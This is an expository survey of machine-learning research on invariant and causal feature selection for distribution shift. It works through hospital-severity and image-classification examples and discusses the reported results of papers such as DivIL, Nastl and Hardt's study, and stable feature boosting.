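After a rejection, Li and Xie train a second network on a subsample. They group the images by the first network's prediction and keep equal numbers of each label within each group. If the first network relied on colour, colour no longer predicts the label in this subsample, so the second network has to use shape. They prove that this method gives the best worst-case performance if, among other things, the first network learned only the unreliable feature and there are no hidden variables.

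The second network passed the test and reached 57.9% accuracy in the environment with reversed colours, compared with 10.0% for ordinary training. A network using only shape could reach at most 75%, because a quarter of the labels were random errors. When the training environments contained conflicting colours, the first network relied less on colour, and the second network scored only 27.0%, compared with 49.9% for ordinary training.

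If the test does not reject the first network, its features may still not be causal, though Li and Xie suggest that they are. Calling a feature reliable is a claim about every environment where someone may use the model. No number of hospitals where the relationship holds can prove that claim, because one hospital where it differs would refute it.

The rule (X1 + X2)/2 can pass such a test for several reasons:

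- **The validation hospital has the same a.** If it differs only in exposure, no sample is large enough to reject the rule.
- **The difference is small.** If a = 1.1 at the validation hospital, a test with 200 patients would reject the rule in only about one sample in five, even if we knew the training distribution exactly.
- **The test compares only averages.** At a hospital with a = 0, patients for whom the rule predicts 2 still have an average severity of 2, and the same is true of every other prediction. But severity now varies around the prediction with variance 1.5 instead of 0.5, so the error has tripled.

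The last problem does not arise in quite this form for yes-or-no outcomes, where the average determines the whole distribution.

A rejection shows that a relationship changed, but not why. Li and Xie assume that the equation for Y is the same everywhere. But if a hospital labelled its X-rays more liberally, as Mount Sinai did in the pneumonia study, the test could reject a network that used only the lungs.

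### Comparing sensitivity across environments

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a check that examines each feature of a trained model separately. They calculate the *normalised sensitivity ratio* (NSR) as follows:

1. Choose one environment as the reference.
2. In each other environment, replace the feature's values with random values from the reference environment, and measure how much the model's output changes on average, ignoring the sign.
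3. Divide the variance of these average changes between environments by the square of their mean.

The method treats a feature as causal if the ratio is close to zero. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that the ratio perfectly separates causal from non-causal features in a linear system where the causal features have the same distribution in every environment and the averages of the others shift between environments. The proof requires at least three environments, and the shifts from the reference must not all be the same size.

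For a linear model, the feature's weight cancels out in step 3. This lets the method detect unreliable features with small weights, but it also means that the ratio depends only on how the feature is distributed in each environment. It does not use the outcome at all, so it can go wrong in both directions in the three-variable example:

| Three hospitals, the first as reference | Ratio for exposure | Ratio for antibiotics |
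|---|---|---|
| a = 1 at all, exposure has variance 1, 4 and 9 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| a = 1, 1 and −1, exposure has variance 1 at all | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, exposure looks less reliable than antibiotics, even though exposure is the only cause. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that the method can misclassify causes whose distribution shifts. In the second row, antibiotics have variance 3 at every hospital, so the ratio is zero. But their relationship with severity reverses at the third hospital, where the rule (X1 + X2)/2 has an error of 3.5.

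The ratio can also miss features that do fit the assumed pattern. When shifts are small, halving them makes the ratio about 16 times smaller. The ratio also works poorly when shifts are symmetric. In a simulation with shifts of 0, 1 and −1, with 0 as the reference, the AUC for telling the two kinds of features apart was 0.58, close to chance. Changing the last shift to −0.4 raised the AUC to 1.

Results on real data were weak. For bicycle rentals, Vlontzos and colleagues counted eight of twelve features as causal, based on domain knowledge. The best versions of their method ranked the features by reliability, and on average 75% of the top seven were among these eight, compared with 67% for a random choice. Temperature was one of the eight, but its average differed by 6 to 9 °C between the periods they used as environments, which violates the method's assumption about causal features. For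 wine quality, between 50% and 57% of the top-ranked features were among those counted as causal, compared with 55% for a random choice.

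## When the chosen set is too small

A model trained to ignore unreliable features may also ignore some reliable information, and fail when what it kept is no longer enough. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this *over-invariance*.

They start from a set C that is stable in both the training and the test data, meaning that it gives the same average outcome as all the features do. A subset O of C is over-invariant if

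E_train[Y|O] = E_train[Y|C], but E_test[Y|O] ≠ E_test[Y|C].

Using O instead of C therefore costs nothing in training but loses information later.

Wang and colleagues call C an invariant feature, but they do not require its relationship with Y to stay the same. The set of all features always qualifies, even if it includes antibiotics and doctors change how they prescribe them, but exposure alone does not qualify if antibiotics add information about Y in training. The definition fits best when the reliable features contain all the information in the data about the outcome.

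### Cats without visible feet

*Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical classifier trained on images in which every cat's feet are visible. Cat feet are sufficient to recognise a cat but not necessary, because a photograph may not show them. Pointed ears are necessary but not sufficient, because foxes have them too. If the task is to tell cats from foxes, a short muzzle is both necessary and sufficient.

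Suppose half of all images show cats, and feet and muzzle each identify every cat in training. In the new images, half of the cats have their feet hidden. A classifier that uses only the muzzle is still always right, but one that uses only the feet is right 75% of the time. The feet are over-invariant. The training data cannot show this, because the two features always appear together in it and each is a minimal stable set.

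Keeping both features may not be enough. The rules "cat if either feature is present" and "cat if both are present" are both perfect in training, but the first gets all the new images right and the second gets only 75% right.

Yang and colleagues propose choosing features by the probability that they are both necessary and sufficient. If nothing confounds the feature C with Y, and changing C can push the label in only one direction, this probability is

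P(Y = 1|C = 1) − P(Y = 1|C = 0).

For the feet, it is 1 − 0 = 1 in training and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 in the new images. Maximising it in training would therefore not reveal the problem with the feet. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the test error that has a separate term for cases outside the training support, such as the cats without visible feet.

Their method can help when the features do differ in training. In their synthetic data, the merely sufficient feature was sometimes present without the necessary and sufficient one. In one setting, the learned representation had a distance correlation (a measure of dependence that ranges from 0 to 1) of 0.90 with the necessary and sufficient feature and 0.65 with the merely sufficient one. The gains on real images were small. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the basic version averaged 86.0% accuracy, against 85.5%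 for ordinary training.

### When over-invariance cannot occur

Suppose that P(Y|X) is the same in training and testing, and that every combination of features in the test data was also possible in training. No subset can then be over-invariant. C is stable in training and O matches it there, so O is stable in training too. By the argument behind the covariate-shift theorem of Xu and colleagues, both sets remain stable in the test data, so

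E_test[Y|O] = E_test[Y|X] = E_test[Y|C].

Over-invariance therefore occurs only when feature values appear in new combinations or the relationship between the features and Y changes. The cats with hidden feet have a new combination of feature values.

If the relationship between the features and the outcome changes, a larger feature set may not help. Suppose severity is Y = X1 + bX3 + e, where X3 is age, unrelated to exposure, and b is 0 at the training hospitals but 1 when a new strain arrives. The set {X1} is over-invariant by the definition, but a model that also used age would learn a weight of 0 for it and make the same predictions as a model that used only X1.

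With limited data, covariate shift alone can cause a similar loss. Let b = 1 everywhere, and suppose that age has a standard deviation of 0.1 at the training hospital and 2 at a new one. Leaving out age raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.01 in training, but from 1 to 5 at the new hospital. With 500 patients, a test at the 5% level would fail to detect the effect of age in about two samples in five. This is an error in the estimated stable set rather than over-invariance, and more data would correct it.

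### What the synthetic experiment measures

Wang and colleagues looked for over-invariance in simulated data with a label y of 1 or −1 and 16 features:

- Eight reliable features average 10y. Two of them have a standard deviation of 5, two of 3, two of 1 and two of 0.1.
- Eight unreliable features average 10 times a second variable, which equals y in 70% of training cases and 30% of test cases.

The researchers trained small networks with IRMv1 and with VREx, which penalises differences in average loss between environments. They measured the strength of a group of features by setting all other inputs to 0 and calculating the norm (length) of the network's internal representation. The reliable features differed in strength, and the researchers concluded that the two methods neglect some of them.

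This simulation cannot produce over-invariance as Wang and colleagues define it. The joint distribution of the reliable features and the label is the same in training and testing, so a subset that predicts the label as well as all eight reliable features in training also does so in testing. A single feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 predicts the label almost perfectly in both. Features with larger standard deviations are less informative, although they describe these as more important. One with a standard deviation of 5 predicts the label correctly about 98% of the time.

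The norm is also an imperfect measure of what a network uses. It measures the size of the representation when only certain inputs are present, but the final layer may zero out a large part of the representation or amplify a small one. Setting the other inputs to 0 creates cases unlike any in training. For a feature that averages 10 or −10 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0 is 100 standard deviations from either average.

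Comparing norms between networks is harder still. If one network's representation is ten times as large as another's and its final weights are a tenth as large, its strengths are ten times as high but its predictions are the same. A more direct test would remove one reliable signal from the test cases and measure how much accuracy falls.

The paper's pictures of graphs are more direct evidence. In some synthetic graphs where the researchers knew which part determined the label, an invariant learning method called CIGA highlighted only some of that part. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

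### Gains from DivIL

DivIL adds a *contrastive loss* to an existing invariant method. This loss trains the network to produce similar representations for a case and a randomly altered copy of it, and dissimilar representations for different cases. This encourages the network to keep details that it doesn't need for predicting the training labels. DivIL also sets part of the representation to zero when calculating this loss.

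| Test | Existing method | Alone | With DivIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with reversed colours | IRMv1 | 65.3% | 66.4% |
| Digits with reversed colours | VREx | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| Digits with reversed colours | Fishr | 69.2% | 69.3% |
| Synthetic graphs, strongest misleading correlation | CIGA | 59.6% | 66.9% |
| Drug activity, average AUC over six tests | CIGA | 0.707 | 0.718 |
| Logical relation between sentences, new sources | Supervised contrastive loss | 56.6% | 59.2% |

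The gains on coloured digits are no larger than the typical variation between runs. The gain on synthetic graphs is larger, but the standard deviations are 4.6 and 6.6 percentage points over five runs.

Even clear gains wouldn't prove that over-invariance was the problem. In the sentence task, adding the contrastive loss also raised accuracy on new examples from the training source, from 77.6% to 79.3%. Over-invariance doesn't lower accuracy under the training distribution, so correcting it cannot explain this improvement. The contrastive loss doesn't use labels, so it may preserve misleading details as well as reliable ones.

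### Keeping redundant features

The benefit of redundancy is easier to see in the infection example. Suppose five measurements all equal exposure at the training hospitals. A later hospital misses each measurement for 20% of patients, independently of the other measurements, and enters the average value, 0, instead. A model that uses one measurement has a mean squared error of 1.2 there, compared with about 1.07 for a model that averages all five.

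A minimal stable set would keep only one of the five features. A penalty on squared weights would instead give each a weight of 1/5, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares among all weights that add up to 1.

Redundancy can help even if one copy is unreliable and the analyst doesn't know which. In the earlier ward score example, averaging the score with exposure gave an error of 1.5 at the new hospital, while choosing one of the two at random would give an expected error of 2. However, an analyst who knew how the hospital assigned wards should still leave out the ward score.

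### Accepting partial invariance

A set can also be too small because the method requires too much invariance. As *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out, adding an environment can shrink but never enlarge the set of features that are invariant across all environments. The method may then lose information that only some environments share.

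The method sometimes also checks the wrong kind of invariance. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) tested a stress detector that used only the 257 features that did not differ significantly between datasets. The detector performed poorly when trained on a control group and tested on people with opioid use disorder. Such a selection would exclude exposure whenever it varied between hospitals, even if its effect on severity were always the same.

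Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, consider causes whose effects do change. In their example,

Y = x1 + c · x2 + e and x3 = Y + noise,

where c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. For example, x2 could be a treatment that helps against one strain of an infection but worsens another. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps only x1. This is not over-invariance as Wang and colleagues define it, because x2 is already informative in training.

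*Partial invariance*, the proposed remedy, applies IRM only within a group of similar environments. If c is the same throughout the group, the method can keep x2 and still reject x3, which is an effect of Y. When x1, x2 and e are independent with variance 1, keeping x2 lowers the error from 2 to 1. But if the new environment has the opposite value of c, the error is 5. Using x2 is worthwhile only if the analyst has at least a 75% chance of choosing the right group.

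Choraria and colleagues prove that the method can recover a partly invariant feature if the analyst knows which environments are close to a reference environment. The guarantee weakens as the number of these environments grows. The guaranteed probability is about 75% for five environments and 32% for 20 when there are 20 causes, at most two effects differ from the reference in each environment, and other effects can take more than twice as many values as the effect of interest. They also note that ordinary training would probably beat both versions of IRM in this theoretical setting, because all the features are causes. Invariance becomes useful when there are also features caused by Y.

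In one experiment, they predicted the prices of houses built between 1970 and 2010 from those of older houses:

| Method | Years of construction used in training | Average error | Error in the worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| Ordinary regression | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| IRM | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

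Most of the improvement in average error came from leaving out the oldest houses, since ordinary regression did almost as well as IRM on the later period. But IRM did better in the worst decade.

### The case for compression

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that models often keep too much information. They call invariant features *fully informative* if the other features add no further information about the label, and *partially informative* if the others do. They consider the invariant features fully informative in most human-labelled data, since people usually label an animal by its shape and not by the background.

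Suppose a reliable feature R always equals Y, and a shortcut K matches Y 90% of the time. Both features are either 0 or 1. The rule "predict 1 if R + K/2 exceeds 3/4" is right for all four combinations, so testing it in more environments with these values would not reveal a problem. But if K is later 2 when R is 0, the rule predicts 1 even though Y is 0.

The *information bottleneck* favours the representation that preserves the information about Y with the least *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to record the representation. If Y is 0 or 1 equally often, R takes 1 bit, while R and K together take about 1.47 bits. K alone also takes 1 bit but is wrong 10% of the time, so compression selects R.

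Compression alone can also select the wrong feature. Suppose Y is 1 when exactly one of two binary causes is 1, except that 25% of the labels are flipped at random. Suppose also that an effect of Y matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another. The effect takes 1 bit and is more accurate than the two causes, which take 2 bits and predict Y correctly 75% of the time. Even if the causes were compressed to 1 bit, they would still be less accurate than the effect. The invariance constraint is needed here to exclude the effect, because how often it matches Y varies between environments.

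Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two by choosing the accurate invariant predictor with the least entropy. Entropy is hard to calculate, so in practice they penalise the variance of the network's output. The table shows accuracy in new environments.

| Test | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour adds no information | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
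| Digits, colour adds information | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Animals (Terra Incognita) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects (COCO) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The digit results fit the theory well. When colour added information, the bottleneck without invariance reached only 50.2% accuracy, about the same as guessing between the two classes. Combining the bottleneck with invariance was less reliable elsewhere. In a synthetic task with fully informative features and six environments, the combination had an error rate of 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone.

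### Which approach fits which process

The guarantee for compression does not cover the cats with hidden feet. For fully informative features, Ahuja and colleagues assume that the training data include every value the invariant features will take later. They prove that without this overlap, no algorithm can guarantee success in their classification model. If feet and muzzle are both invariant features, a muzzle without visible feet is a combination missing from the training data.

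Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider the overlap assumption strong and argue that success is possible without it. They also describe two situations where the combined method fails to learn the invariant features. Their alternative can work with a single environment, but it requires working out how a case would have looked if some feature had been different (counterfactual inference).

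Compression does not necessarily cause over-invariance either. If feet and muzzle always agree in training, recording both takes 1 bit, the same as recording either one, so dropping the muzzle would not reduce entropy. If the feet were hidden at random in even 2% of the training images of cats, recording both would take more than 1 bit, and compression would correctly keep only the muzzle.

The right response therefore depends on how the data arise:

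| Process | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Several reliable signals agree in training, but some may be missing later | Keep them all, with a rule that still works when one is missing |
| A cause has different effects in different groups of environments, and the new environment's group is known | Require invariance only within that group |
| The reliable features contain all the information about Y and already cover their later range, while other features are noisy copies | Compress |
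| An unstable effect of Y adds information in training | Require invariance, and compress if there are also noisy copies |

If a signal and a shortcut always agree in training, the data cannot show which row applies.

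## Whether causal features predict better under real shifts

A model that uses only the direct causes of Y is somewhat less accurate at the training hospitals but limits the worst-case error elsewhere. The usual justification is that if everything except the equation for Y may change, no other model has a lower worst-case error.

### The worst-case argument

Take any rule f(X1,X2) that predicts severity from exposure and antibiotics. At a hospital that gives antibiotics regardless of severity (a = 0), X2 carries no information about Y, so the rule's mean squared error there is

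1 + E[(f(X1,X2) − X1)²].

Any rule other than X1 therefore has an error above 1 at this hospital. X1 has an error of 1 at every hospital, because only the noise e remains. So X1 has the lowest worst-case error in any collection of hospitals that includes one with a = 0. If a is unbounded, the error of any linear rule that gives antibiotics nonzero weight is also unbounded.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the general argument before testing it. It needs these premises:

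- The features include every direct cause of Y.
- The equation for Y, including its noise, is the same in every environment.
- The new environment results from interventions on the features, and these may be arbitrarily large.

The first two premises make the causal rule reliable. Without the third, which makes competing rules unreliable, those rules may predict better than the causal one in every environment where the model is ever used.

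### When antibiotics are still worth using

At a new hospital, the rule (X1 + X2)/2 has the error [(1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1]/4. This is below 1, the error of the causal rule, when

a² − 3a + 1 < 0,

which means that a lies between (3 − √5)/2 and (3 + √5)/2, or about 0.38 and 2.62. If every hospital has a value between 0.5 and 2, the rule's highest error is 0.875. The causal rule then loses even on the worst case.

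The range applies when exposure has variance 1 at the new hospital. With a variance of 4, the range shrinks to between 0.54 and 1.86, because a wrong value of a increases prediction error more when exposure varies more.

If a has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s across new hospitals, the average error of (X1 + X2)/2 is 0.5 + s²/2. This predictor beats the causal rule on average when s is below 1, even if it does much worse at a few hospitals. We need data to tell whether real environments differ by more than this.

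### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt compared feature sets on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on another group. They classed a feature as *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The larger set of *arguably causal* features adds those that plausibly affect the outcome or may both affect it and be affected by it. In five tasks, some features were clearly effects of the outcome.

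| Task | New group | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | No high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | The US South | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hypertension | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Diabetes | Another racial group | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

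For diabetes, the four causal features were education, sex, marital status and past smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also leads people to change how they live. High blood pressure and heart disease were among the effects.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. They tuned and selected them using only data from the training groups, as someone preparing a model for a new place would have to.

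In all 16 tasks, models with all the features predicted best, or within the margin of error of the best, on both the training groups and the new group. Models with the arguably causal features also did better than models with only the causal ones, or matched them within the margin of error, in every task and on both sets of groups. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

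The causal models did not keep their accuracy better in the new group either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all the features. The drop was smaller with the causal features only for death in hospital, where the causal models predicted the more common outcome regardless of their inputs, which can keep accuracy stable between groups.

"Up to the margin of error" allows for ties, and in some tasks the accuracies differed little. The table gives the approximate scales of Nastl and Hardt's accuracy charts, which cover the three feature sets and a constant prediction.

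| Task | Accuracy in training groups | Accuracy in new group |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 70–80% | 60–80% |
| Death in hospital | 90–96% | 87–89% |
| Unemployment | 96.6–97.4% | 95–96% |
| Diabetes | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |

The choice of features made a large difference for predicting income, but for diabetes even the constant prediction was within about one percentage point of the best model.

### Effects of the outcome and causal methods

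On their own, features that are effects of the outcome predicted no better than a constant in the training groups, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new group. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new group in all five tasks.

We would expect this if the relationship between these features and the outcome changed only moderately. For unemployment, the effects included the number of weeks worked in the past year. Being unemployed reduces this number almost by definition, whether or not the person has a high-school diploma.

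Eight tasks had enough training groups to test five methods designed to find invariant relationships, including invariant risk minimization. None of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. They may have recovered something like the causal features or just learned weak predictors, and the results are consistent with both.

Algorithms that search for causes usually found none. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm, which infers the direction of cause and effect from conditional independence, did so in four of 14. PC listed weeks worked as a cause of unemployment and high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although both are more plausibly effects. None of the sets these algorithms returned predicted better than the full set of features.

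### Were the causal sets too small, or wrong?

Nastl and Hardt classified features by judgement, so they checked whether a single misclassification could explain the result. They removed each causal feature in turn, and added each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. These checks used about 460,000 more models, and almost none of the subsets beat the full set of features.

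The exception was predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly. Models were more accurate at new schools without the feature recording which skill the question tested, perhaps partly because the mix of skills differed greatly between schools. But the skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the one case in which dropping a feature helped does not support causal selection.

A more serious objection is that important causes were missing. For death in hospital, the causal set contained only five of the 7,491 features, such as age and sex, and none of the patient's vital signs. The first premise of the worst-case argument is that the set includes every direct cause, and no one would expect that of these five. The arguably causal sets come closer to meeting this premise, but they also include possible effects. In some tasks they contain nearly all the features, such as 39 of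 40 for sepsis, so comparing them with the full set reveals little.

Discarding features on causal grounds did not help in these data, but the study does not show how a complete set of direct causes would have performed. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in this kind of data.

### Proxies for missing causes

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that non-causal features help because environments often differ in hidden variables that influence both the features and the outcome. A feature that provides information about such a variable can make predictions more robust, even if it does not cause the outcome.

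The earlier example with the rash illustrates this. A hidden weakness H makes infections more severe and also causes a rash V, so that Y = X1 + H + e and V = H + u. Suppose patients at a new hospital are weaker, with an average H of 2 instead of 0:

| Rule | Error at training hospital | Error at new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| X1, the only recorded cause | 2 | 6 |
| X1 + V/2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Unlike exposure, the rash indicates that the patients are weaker. This advantage depends on the rash continuing to reflect the weakness. If the new hospital treated rashes, V could become misleading.

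Reddy and colleagues also simulated data in which Y rises with X within every environment but falls with X in the pooled data because of a hidden variable. A regression on X alone estimated a downward slope, and methods such as invariant risk minimization behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment corrected the direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved predictions further.

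Some of Nastl and Hardt's results fit this explanation. Knowing the US state helped predict hypertension, presumably because it is a proxy for social and economic conditions. Knowing the hospital helped predict sepsis in a task where the groups differed in how long patients had stayed in intensive care. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, where the hospital itself was new, relying on the hospital was a harmful shortcut.

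*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its models were trained on patients aged up to 75 and tested on older ones. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a model with only causal inputs is optimal in the worst case, but a version that also used non-causal variables did even better than the causal-only model in this test.

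### Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, mostly of images, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods. Such results could mean that unreliable features are rarely a problem, or that the tests were too easy because their environments did not make those features unreliable.

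In these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are often also more accurate in the new ones, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. The infection example shows how this pattern depends on the new environment. The rules below give antibiotics a weight of w and exposure a weight of 1 − w.

| Weight on antibiotics | Error in training (a = 1) | New hospital, a = 0.8 | New hospital, a = 0 |
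|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.50 |

Someone who tested only with the hospital at a = 0.8 might conclude that relying more on antibiotics is always better, but the ranking reverses at a = 0.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on unreliable features, and show that accuracy on the line should not appear when these conditions hold. Yet it appears in most leading benchmarks. A later version of the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build better benchmarks.

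The choice of environments can matter even in a single artificial task. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes tests with coloured digits in which colour agreed with the label in some environments and this relationship was reversed in another. The methods did badly only in the reversed environment. Adding a second reversed environment brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median, but adding another unreversed one did not.

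Averages may also hide harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets and found groups of cases in which the accuracy-on-the-line pattern does not hold. Any such search will turn up some groups by chance, but these had recognisable common content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

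These papers give reason to doubt that benchmark results carry over to practice, but they don't show that causal models would predict better on better benchmarks. A critic could always say a benchmark's shifts were too mild when causal models do worse on it. Nastl and Hardt place the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods, who would need to provide real data on which the methods succeed.

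Their simulations suggest that such data may be uncommon. They shifted causes, effects and hidden variables by increasing amounts, and causal features predicted best only when the shift was large and confined to the effects of the outcome. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), too, a method based on invariant features did about as well on a collection of school records as pooling the data, probably because the schools differed little.

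Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases that may be more favourable to causal features. In one, hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A model trained on the hospitals' records could classify asthmatic patients as safe to treat at home. Removing features that are effects of the outcome would not prevent this mistake, since asthma is a cause, so the model needs to account for the treatment.

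Models trained on raw hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the record system changed in 2008. Accuracy held up well when researchers first grouped the measurements into clinical concepts. This may support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships.

*CAFE* (2026) reports a more recent success for a method that constructs features using an approximate causal graph. The method kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when the data shifted from California to Texas and Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. The data come from Folktables, the source of several of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The method uses the graph only as a soft guide, so this is not a test of models restricted to causes. The share of performance retained is also a poor measure by itself, because a model that always makes the same prediction can score well on it.

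### Using a few labelled cases

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why invariant methods often perform worse than ordinary training. The invariant features usually cannot be identified from the data, and even the right features may predict only weakly in the new environment. The researchers therefore consider an analyst who has a list of feature sets that may be invariant and a few labelled cases from the new environment.

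For linear regression with enough training data, they show that the analyst can exploit the list if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by at least an amount of order

log(k)/n,

where k is the number of candidates and n the number of labelled cases. This also requires that the features do not shift too much. If the difference is much smaller, no algorithm can reliably gain from the list. Large shifts tend to make the differences larger, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

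In the infection example, the candidates could be X1 and (X1 + X2)/2. At a hospital with a = 0, their errors are 1 and 1.5, and comparing them on 25 patients with known severity would select the better rule in about 19 of 20 samples. At a = 0.3, the errors are 1 and about 1.1, and the comparison would need about 450 patients to be as reliable. A wrong choice would also add only about 0.1 to the error, compared with 0.5 at a = 0. Kostin and colleagues use a more careful procedure, because ordinary cross-validation can need larger differences between candidates than their procedure does.

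### Which invariant information to transfer

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) show in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that using as much invariant information as possible can increase the worst-case error when there are no labels from the new environment.

One method separates features whose equations never change from features whose equations may change. It predicts Y from some or all of the unchanging features by calculating the average outcome as if someone had set the changeable features from outside, without regard to Y. Including all the unchanging features is optimal if Y does not directly cause any feature that lies downstream of a changeable effect of Y. Otherwise, a smaller set may be safer.

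Suppose 20% of patients have a serious infection. Without treatment, all of them have a fever, as do a quarter of the other patients. A drug suppresses fever completely, and hospitals differ in whom they give it to. The link from infection and drug to fever never changes. Now compare two rules:

- **Using fever.** Predict a 50% risk of infection for untreated patients with a fever, 0% for untreated patients without one and 20% for treated patients.
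- **Ignoring fever.** Predict 20% for everyone.

If a hospital gives the drug without regard to infection, the first rule's mean squared error is between 0.10 and 0.16, while the second rule's is always 0.16. But if a hospital gives the drug to exactly those patients who are infected, the first rule's error rises to 0.178, because it predicts only 20% for every infected patient and 50% for some healthy ones.

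To find the safest set, Liu and colleagues train a neural network to represent the changeable equations and make the error as large as possible. They then choose the subset with the lowest worst-case error. They also prove that many subsets must have the same worst-case error, which reduces the number they need to check. When they predicted how well people with Alzheimer's disease cope with daily activities, their estimates ranked the subsets consistently with the highest errors across patient groups, while validation error did not.

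### When people react to the predictions

Predictions can also cause shifts. Kühne and colleagues study games in which one side publishes a prediction rule and the other then changes some features for its own benefit. In their example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Customers who want a lower premium can install safety features, which reduces the true risk, or choose another colour, which does not. Under a rule based only on causes, choosing another colour would not lower the premium.

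Using only causal features may be too cautious. If customers cannot manipulate some effect of the outcome, the insurer can use it safely. The stable blanket keeps such effects and leaves out only those that customers can manipulate, along with anything those effects cause. Kühne and colleagues prove that, whatever customers do, predicting from the stable blanket gives the lowest error among all predictors that avoid the excluded features.

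Suppose a health insurer pays hospitals more for patients with higher predicted severity. If the prediction is (X1 + X2)/2, a hospital could raise its payments by giving every patient c extra units of antibiotics. Predictions would rise by c/2 with no change in severity, and the error would rise from 0.5 to 0.5 + c²/4. With c = 2, the error would be 1.5, which is worse than using exposure alone. If the records also include fever, and hospitals cannot manipulate it, a rule based on exposure and fever has an error of 0.5 regardless of c.

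The stable blanket may not be the best of all possible predictors. Kühne and colleagues give conditions under which it has the lowest worst-case error, and examples where those conditions fail and another predictor does better. The insurer must also know which features the other side can change.

### Adapting unstable features without labels

All these approaches decide in advance which features to use. *Stable Feature Boosting*, the method proposed in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, instead relearns how to use the unreliable features in each new environment. It needs data from that environment but no labels:

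1. A model that uses only invariant features assigns provisional labels to the new cases.
2. A second model learns how the other features relate to these labels.
3. A correction accounts for the expected mistakes in the provisional labels.
4. The method combines the predictions of the two models.

Suppose the shape of a digit gives the right class 75% of the time everywhere, and both classes are equally common. In a new environment, the colour that used to indicate class 1 now does so only 10% of the time. Among images with this colour, the share with a provisional label of 1 is

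0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30.

Because we know that the provisional labels are right 75% of the time, we can work backwards to the true share:

(0.30 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10.

The method needs no true labels to detect that colour is reversed. It can then reach 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape alone.

This works under three conditions. The invariant features must have the same relationship to the outcome in every environment, they must be informative in the new environment, and the two groups of features must be independent of each other given the outcome and the environment. With this independence and sufficient unlabelled data, even a first model that is only slightly better than chance is enough. The independence condition rules out cases where the features matter only in combination, for example when Y is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1.

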